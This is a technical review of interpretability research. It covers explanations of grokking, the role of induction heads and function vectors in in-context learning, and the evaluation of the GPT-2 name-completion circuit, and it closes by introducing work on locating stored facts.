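Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset account guaranteed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%, which is true of any network. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it does not specify how ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication. Wu and colleagues' own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as checking every pair of inputs.

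Their account keeps part of each earlier one. The weights of each neuron come from a small set of vectors that the matrices only swap among themselves, as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. Such weights are built from a single family of matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Chughtai and colleagues had also found that networks learned one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The new account was not built to explain this difference, but it does so by showing that the common family needs at least 25 neurons and the rarer one at least 100.

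In most of the networks where the proof failed, Wu and colleagues found specific ways in which the weights departed from their account, so the method had correctly exposed a gap in their understanding. A failed proof counts less against an explanation than a successful one counts for it, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. The coset account may therefore be incomplete rather than wrong.

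### Circuit efficiency

None of this explains why the general algorithm takes over so late. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the correct answers. This usually requires larger weights, while weight decay favours smaller ones. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

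"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" attributes grokking to three conditions. The network can fit the training data with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient (it needs smaller weights to produce the same outputs), and the network learns it more slowly. The network therefore memorises first. Later, training can reduce the combined training loss and weight penalty by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. In a simple simulation, grokking occurred when all three conditions held. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when the network learned both circuits equally fast, there was no delay.

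The account can be tested by varying the amount of training data. Memorising more examples takes more weight norm, whereas a general rule already covers new examples. Suppose that memorising needs one unit of norm for every ten examples, while the general rule always needs 50 units. Memorising then needs less norm below 500 examples, and the rule needs less above 500. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. The difference in norm matters only with weight decay, but the strength of the decay shouldn't move the crossover, because it penalises both circuits alike.

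They made four predictions and tested them on addition modulo 113:

| Prediction | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More data makes memorising less efficient but leaves generalising unchanged | Compare networks trained on random labels with networks that use the general algorithm | Confirmed, with large differences between runs |
| A network that has generalised will return to memorising if its data fall below the critical size ("ungrokking") | Train on all pairs, then continue on a small subset | Test accuracy dropped sharply, from high to near zero, around a threshold |
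| The strength of weight decay does not affect accuracy after ungrokking | Repeat with different strengths | The curves almost coincided |
| Near the critical size, a network may generalise late but only partly ("semi-grokking") | Train 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs | At least six clear cases, including one that ended at 83% accuracy |

The ungrokking results are the most impressive. Varma and colleagues knew of no earlier report of ungrokking, and their account predicted both a sharp threshold and a factor that should have no effect. Networks often forget old skills when trained on new material, but here the researchers only removed examples. They found the same pattern on many other tasks.

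Semi-grokking is weaker evidence, as Varma and colleagues accept. Their account allowed either that both circuits would contribute to the output near the critical size or that one would dominate. Many runs also stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully, so some of the six might have generalised fully with more training.

The account does not explain why the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as the training set shrinks. The account also depends on weight decay, although Power and colleagues had observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues concluded that their explanation was incomplete but not wrong, and suggested that gradient descent might itself favour efficient circuits.

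### Grokking without weight decay

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a change from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy phase, the network fits the data by reweighting features it had at the start, and in the rich phase it learns new ones. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues showed this without weight decay in shallow networks trained on squared error. So grokking doesn't always require weight decay to reduce the weight norm. But this doesn't explain why deeper networks, or those trained with the more common cross-entropy loss, often need weight decay to grok.

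Prieto and colleagues trace that need to rounding errors. Cross-entropy loss uses the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.73. Doubling both scores raises this to 0.88 without changing which answer wins. So once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its scores. Prieto and colleagues found that updates to the weights soon pointed largely in the direction that does this.

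Eventually the computer can't represent the difference between the scores. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 leaves it at 1. With two possible answers, the loss on an example becomes exactly zero once the correct answer leads by about 17. The correct answer's score then gives no further signal for learning, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

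They tested the idea with several interventions, all without weight decay:

- They changed the precision of the softmax calculation. Collapse came earlier with 16-bit numbers and later with 64-bit numbers, and generalisation stopped when collapse began.
- They replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance on new data now grokked, even though their weight norms rose substantially.
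- They removed the part of each update that points along the current weights, which mostly just scales up the scores. The delay disappeared, and one transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

Ungrokking and these interventions support different accounts. Circuit efficiency implies that a network which already generalises will return to memorising when it has less data, and that the strength of weight decay won't matter when it does. Neither follows from the lazy-to-rich account or softmax collapse. But circuit efficiency gives no reason for the number format to matter. Its assumption that the generalising circuit is slow to learn also looks less fundamental after the third intervention, since removing the scaling removed the delay.

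The accounts could still both be right. For a large class of networks, gradient descent without weight decay tends to increase the correct answer's lead relative to the weight norm, even after the network has fitted the data. This ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency, and softmax collapse would interrupt its increase. Efficiency would then determine which solution training moves towards, and scaling would explain much of why it takes so long to get there. An experiment could test this by attempting ungrokking without weight decay, using the slower-growing function to prevent collapse. If efficiency still determines the outcome, the network should eventually return to memorising when trained on less than a critical amount of data.

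Softmax collapse can't be the full explanation either. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise when trained without regularisation on squared error, which doesn't use softmax.

### Predicting the length of the delay

An account of grokking that predicts only that generalisation comes "later" is hard to refute. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that earlier work describes grokking and the circuits that result but does not explain why grokking takes so long. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) derived bounds on the delay for ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship with a penalty on large weights. They proved that a model with more weights than it needs can fit the training data early, do badly on new data for a long time, and eventually reach arbitrarily low error on new data.

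A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If the training data don't constrain some combination of weights, only weight decay changes it. Each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay. If both are 0.01, its random starting value takes about 6,900 steps to halve, and the model may have fitted the data long before then. Doubling λ halves that time. Xu and colleagues show that the right settings can lengthen the delay or remove it, and that their bounds also capture how grokking behaves in non-linear networks.

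This model has no competing circuits, learns no new features and uses no softmax, so none of those is necessary for grokking in general. Prieto and colleagues note that Neil Mallinar and colleagues have also produced grokking without neural networks or gradient-based training. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports that in the flatness experiment by Ting Han and colleagues, the penalty sometimes created a delay that would not otherwise have occurred.

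*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (October 2026) analysed another simple model, without weight decay. Its delay depends jointly on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, regularisation and the number of examples relative to the number of inputs. Even after the model has nearly learned the useful pattern, leftover fitting to irrelevant inputs can keep its test accuracy down. Similar learning curves can therefore have different causes, so a curve showing late generalisation is not enough to determine which account is right for a given network.

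## Induction heads: what drives learning from the prompt?

A network that groks modular addition learns by changing its weights, but language models can also learn a task from their prompt while their weights stay fixed. This is called in-context learning. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a good model continues with "Cairo", even though the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. In 2022 a team at the AI company Anthropic proposed that one simple circuit might account for most in-context learning. The circuit is real and common, but later experiments suggest that it explains much less than the team had hoped.

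Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure in-context learning. Few-shot accuracy is how often a model gives the right answer after seeing a few examples of a task. The other common measure is how much better a model predicts text when it has more of it to go on. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and

token-loss difference = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token.

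A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used this measure in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, but they acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular ability.

### How two attention heads complete a pattern

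If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

1. At every position, a "previous-token head" records which token came just before. In a Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursleys" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", the position of "leys" gets a record of "urs".
2. When "urs" appears again, the induction head compares it with these records and attends to the position where they match, which is that of "leys".
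3. The induction head copies "leys" forward and so raises its probability as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence repeated within one prompt and checking which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time. The mechanism also implies that an ordinary one-layer transformer can't have induction heads, because it has no earlier head to record what came before each token.

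Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the description in two-layer models by replacing the heads' attention with idealised patterns. For the previous-token head, perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and letting the rule match two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, so the description of this head is good but incomplete.

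### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. Neither happened in ordinary one-layer models. The mistakes also changed as the mechanism would suggest. The models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

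Olsson and colleagues point out that the timing could have another explanation. Models might learn at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other useful circuits. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump, it should now occur even in a one-layer model, and it did. In two-layer models, it came earlier than with the original architecture. A one-layer model can't combine heads across layers, so induction alone is enough for the jump in a small model. In a large model, other circuits could still contribute.

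They also carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, but only in small models. In models built from attention heads alone, nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablations are harder to interpret in models that also have layers of neurons, because the neurons may combine the outputs of several heads. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

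| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples of heads that did more than copy. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching words in a translated sentence. Another helped to sort phrases such as "purple snake" into categories, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the right category. They suggested that such heads match something similar to A and predict something similar to B. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because almost any use of the examples in a prompt could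 count as induction unless someone defines "similar".

Olsson and colleagues found that the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. This should also have raised doubts about the measure, because larger models are generally much better at learning tasks from examples. Olsson and colleagues also found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which a comparison of the 50th and 500th tokens leaves out.

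### Which heads carry few-shot accuracy?

Two other teams, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, found that certain attention heads carry a compact signal for the task in the prompt, which Todd's team called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average on prompts with unshuffled answers and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

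*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, defining each group as the top 2% of heads on its score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than roughly 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores.

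This correlation can mislead anyone who ablates heads by induction score, because the more heads they remove, the more function-vector heads they are likely to include. Yin and Steinhardt first ran the simple version of the ablation on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found, but removing function-vector heads hurt it most.

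They then removed the heads with the highest induction scores except those in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa (ablation with exclusion). In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

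The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as the models got larger. A researcher could therefore name either kind of head as the main source of in-context learning, depending on the measure.

Researchers identify function-vector heads by their effect on few-shot answers, so saying that these heads drive few-shot learning comes close to a redescription. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by choosing the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on others, where the heads could have turned out not to matter. Excluding the heads that score highly on both measures also leaves open how those heads work.

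How much in-context learning relies on induction heads may depend on how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) studied models that duplicate layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. Ablating induction heads hurt both few-shot performance and the prediction of later tokens more in these models than in an ordinary model. Even copying depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that ablating the top induction head significantly harmed copying in three small models, but had weak or no significant effects in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the neurons in the same layer did as much harm or more.

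### What a function vector represents

A function vector for opposites might represent "give the opposite" in the abstract or something tied to how the examples are written. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared vectors for seven relations, including opposites and plurals, in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and in different languages. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular.

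They also used the vectors to steer Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta. One prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, then ended with "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. Adding the vector for opposites had different effects depending on the prompts it came from:

- The vector from open-ended English prompts raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
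- The vector from French prompts raised "su" and "dou", which begin the French words *sucré* and *doux*.
- The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one.

Opiełka and colleagues found other heads whose outputs for the same relation were more alike across formats. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases. But few of these heads were also function-vector heads, and their vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. When the researchers patched activations from one format into another, the function-vector heads again had the causal effect. The model therefore contains a more abstract representation of the relation, but there is little evidence that ordinary few-shot learning depends on it.

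Induction can also involve more than copying tokens. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. The models learned to answer 7 for 3 + 3. In Google's Gemma-2 9B, the circuit resembled an induction circuit but carried the operation "add one" instead of a token. Replacing the outputs of six heads with their outputs on ordinary sums cut accuracy on the altered sums from 86% to zero, and the model went back to adding correctly. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

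Ye and colleagues then tested the heads on a different kind of prompt. If the heads carry "add one", adding their outputs to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=" should make the model favour 4 over 3. Together, nine heads had this effect across the digits. This supports the idea that induction can work on something more abstract than tokens. The "add one" explanation is also more specific than a general appeal to similarity, because it identifies what the heads carry and can be used to predict their effect on other prompts.

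### Training models to form more induction heads, or fewer

Ablation shows what a finished model depends on, but researchers have to change the training to find out whether induction heads help few-shot learning develop. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short random sequences, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They compared these with models trained on natural text alone, using the same amount of computation.

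At the two smaller sizes, the extra copying practice produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers, but it did not consistently improve few-shot performance. At half a billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 23.9 with copying practice and 23.6 without. At 1 billion, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as choosing an item from a list. Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't make a model depend on it. The largest models are a poor test of this, however, because the natural-text model had more induction heads (12 versus 6) and formed them in earlier layers.

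On these simple tasks, ablating induction heads lowered the 1-billion-parameter natural-text model's score by 19.5%, while ablating random heads lowered it by 4.0%. This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's result, but Sabry and Belz chose the heads by induction score alone, so some may also have been function-vector heads. Copying also helps directly when the answer is already in the prompt.

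Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but for one of them they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The model trained this way was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so training on fewer tokens doesn't explain the difference.

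The model could still learn tasks whose answers it had to produce rather than copy, such as naming capitals. On 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples contained the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed. Yin and Steinhardt had seen many of these heads start out as induction heads and had suggested that learning induction helped models develop them. The new result makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because some weaker induction heads still formed and the main comparison used only one training run of each kind.

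The same experiment shows how the token-loss difference hid the problem. The difference jumped early in training in the ordinary model and got worse in the other, even though the two did about equally well on the few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues calculated this measure using only tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly.

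Suppose a third of the tokens near the 500th position complete a pair that appeared earlier, and copying lowers the loss on each by 1.2. The average loss then falls by 0.4, even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. Olsson and colleagues were right about how induction heads work, and probably right that they caused the measured jump. But repeated phrases are so common in ordinary text that the jump mostly reflected copying, so it was a poor guide to how much of few-shot learning the heads explain.

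## The circuit for completing a name in GPT-2

Induction heads are also part of one of the most studied circuits in a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually continues with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues attributed most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The evidence for what individual heads do is stronger than the evidence that the 26 heads together explain how the model does the task.

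The measure of performance was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The right name had the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

### How the heads find the right name

A person could do this task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does something similar:

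1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads do the same job by another route. With help from previous-token heads, they attend to the word after the first "John".
2. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pick up this record from the second "John". They send the next group of heads a signal to avoid John.
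3. Three name-mover heads copy whichever earlier name they attend to. Because of the signal, they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

Two more heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads protect the model from confident mistakes.

"Interpretability in the Wild" finds the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. The paper replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but lets the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final scores. It then tests what each kind of head does. For example, it calculates what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name is among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for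 an average head.

Another test showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The S-inhibition heads also carry some information about the name. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on the position and name signals with new sentences and found that the two could largely be separated.

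The account also predicts that the model will make more errors on new sentences that repeat both names, because it suppresses whichever name appears twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. But a much simpler account, that the model favors the name that has appeared less often, predicts the same results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model detects repetition than that it does so through these particular heads.

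### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, though it should have ruined performance if those heads write the answer. Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues added the eight most influential to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names equally or favoured John. Wang and colleagues suggest that this redundancy comes from dropout in training, which favours networks that still work when some parts are off.

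This is an example of the hydra effect, named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. When other parts compensate, an ablation measures

drop in performance = the part's own contribution − the compensation from other parts.

If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and later heads add an extra 1.5 when it is ablated, the difference falls by only 0.5. For the name movers, the 5% drop is about 0.18 out of 3.56, so a researcher who relied on this ablation would conclude that they hardly matter. Path patching to the final scores avoids this problem by holding the other heads' outputs fixed, so they can't compensate for the change. It showed that the name movers had the largest positive direct effects of any heads.

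### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and let F(C) be the average when they ablate every head outside the circuit C. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name appears twice but keeps the information that a name should come next.

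A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit's own logit difference was 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10. Dividing 3.10 by 3.56 gives the figure that researchers usually quote, 87%. All the layers of neurons were left running in this test, and the model can't do the task if researchers ablate every one of them after the first. The score therefore includes a contribution from neurons that the circuit does not explain.

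Faithfulness can also favour the wrong account. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a gap of only 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did. Completeness is meant to expose such omissions. It requires that, for every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. In other words, the circuit and the model should still match after losing the same heads. In the earlier two-node example, a circuit with only one of the nodes fails this test, because removing that node breaks the circuit while the network still works.

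With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps for their circuit and larger ones for the smaller circuit. But when they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09 for their circuit, nearly as large as the model's logit difference. The smaller circuit did about as badly. The sets this search found usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why removing them had such different effects on the circuit and the model.

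Minimality requires every head v to matter. For each one, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Removing K first prevents the other heads from hiding the contribution of v. Every head in the circuit passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

### Why 87% is hard to interpret

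Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got very different scores:

- Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections gave much higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%.
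- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- Ignoring the token positions at which each head is supposed to act also lowered the scores.
- Sentences beginning "When John and Mary" scored higher than those beginning "When Mary and John".

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence. The real circuit also matches the model's average behaviour but differs from it on many individual sentences.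 Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores of tens of thousands of percent.

Some of these choices change the question, not just the accuracy of the answer. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a good circuit must include the parts that compute it. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with other names keeps that information, so the circuit can omit those parts. Miller and colleagues found the same dependence on the ablation in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection was necessary when they replaced activations with zeros, but not when they replaced them with activations from another input. So even for a fully understood network, there may be no single correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation.

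A faithfulness score can also be far from 1 when researchers have found parts that really matter. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied sentences that mislead readers at first. After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma would fit if he signed the bill, and "was" would fit if "the bill" starts a new clause. Hanna and Mueller built circuits from features found by sparse autoencoders. They defined faithfulness as

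f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

averaged over sentences, where m is the difference in score between the two continuations and ∅ is the model with every feature ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the model.

For two kinds of sentence, Hanna and Mueller's circuits scored 3.48 and 0.20 in Pythia-70m, and 0.23 and 0.07 in the larger Gemma-2-2b. A score of 3.48 is a worse match to the full model than a score of 1. Hanna and Mueller think this circuit lacks many of the features that push towards the opposite reading. For example, if features in the full model contribute +5 and −4, the total is 1, but a circuit with all of the +5 and only −1.5 of the −4 has a total of 3.5. The score of 0.07 suggests that the circuit misses most of the mechanism.

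Yet in both models, turning features for grammatical subjects up and those for objects down, or the reverse, switched which of the two continuations the model preferred, while changing random features did nothing. In Pythia-70m, this also held for a larger collection of nearly 8,000 sentences of each kind. The low scores are evidence against having found the whole mechanism, but not against the claim that these features affect the model's reading.

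### Comparing circuits with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six published circuits instead of asking whether their scores were high. Two came from compiled networks, where the correct circuit is known. The other four are circuits for completing names, continuing repeated sequences (induction), choosing a year later than a given one, and filling in variable names in Python documentation.

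Their three strictest tests start from the null hypothesis that the circuit is ideal, and a circuit passes if the data do not reject it:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model have nearly the same chance of outscoring each other. The circuit's chance must be between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after someone removes the circuit, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
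- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing a randomly added connection does, in over 90% of comparisons.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

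With enough data, a circuit will fail these tests for even a trivial departure from the ideal. A circuit can also pass because there was too little data to detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens for equivalence and independence. The name circuit's failure on minimality does matter in practice, however, because they could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness.

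An easier test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits of a given size by adding random paths from the model's input to its output. To reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. The name circuit did so even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. Wang and colleagues had therefore picked out connections that matter. But random circuits are a weak comparison, and because of non-identifiability, another carefully chosen circuit might do as well.

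Shi and colleagues also found that removing the name circuit did more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size, as expected. Surprisingly, it also did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This second result appeared when they replaced activations with those from an altered sentence but not when they replaced them with zeros, so the size of the damage is not a reliable measure by itself.

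### A common benchmark

MIB, the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues introduced, fixes many of the choices that had varied between papers. It supplies the sentences and pairs each with particular altered versions for patching. A private test set for the name task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. MIB also replaces the single faithfulness score with two, calculated from circuits C_k that keep a share k of the model's connections:

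performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

circuit–model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The first score rises when a circuit includes parts that help the model do the task, so higher is better. The second measures any mismatch with the model, so 0 is best. A faithfulness of 3.48 would raise the first score but count as an error of 2.48 in the second. Mueller and colleagues estimate both scores from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%.

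On the name task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. The best methods did much better than chance, but the integral gives equal weight to every circuit size, including circuits that contain most of the model. A method that recovered nothing with less than 2% of the connections, and everything with more, would still score about 0.02. The scores are meant for ranking methods that find circuits, so they can't be used to check whether researchers have correctly described what the parts of a circuit do.

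### Does the circuit work on other prompts?

Each of the 15 original templates has two people, one of whom gives something to the other. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits found on one version of the task work on another. Their seven versions included sentences with three people, passive sentences, and sentences with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. For each version, an automatic method selected the most important 5% of the model's connections. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit scored worse than the version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

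In GPT-2 small, they compared seven pairs of versions. No pair transferred in both directions, six transferred in one direction and one failed in both. The pair that failed in both directions was names and letters:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on names | Faithfulness on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The model itself gets 99.8% of the letter sentences right, so their difficulty doesn't explain the result. Of all the connections in either circuit, only 30% were in both, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same data.

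Changing only the order of the names also affected how well a circuit transferred. The circuit found on sentences beginning "When Mary and John" scored 0.52 on sentences beginning "When John and Mary", while the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.85. In the other direction, the transferred circuit scored 0.55 and the circuit found on the "When Mary and John" sentences scored 0.59, a difference within the noise. Rai and colleagues point out that a one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other.

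They also showed that a single faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on the name task, and a circuit for the name task scored 0.24 on sequences. But a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Someone who saw only this last circuit and its scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

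These experiments did not test the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified. The automatically found circuits were also rather rough, scoring between 0.52 and 0.85 on the versions they came from, so some may have failed to transfer because the method missed connections. Circuits applied to a different version still usually recovered half or more of the model's behaviour, so the versions probably share some mechanisms.

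For now, the circuit is best regarded as a good but incomplete explanation of GPT-2 small's average behavior on one set of prompts. Parts of it could apply more widely. If name movers copy whatever they attend to, they should also copy "Y" after "Person X gave a drink to Person". Ablating everything outside the original 26 heads on the letter sentences would test whether the rest of the circuit also works on them.

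## Stored facts: locating them and editing them

The name movers in GPT-2 small copy a word that is already in the prompt. To continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to get the answer from its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps such facts, and then to change them. Three claims are easy to run together here:

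- Restoring a particular activation brings a fact back after someone has disrupted it.
- The weights at that place store the fact.
- Changing those weights changes the fact cleanly, so that whatever follows from the fact changes too and everything else stays the same.

The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it supports the other two much less than it seemed to in 2022.

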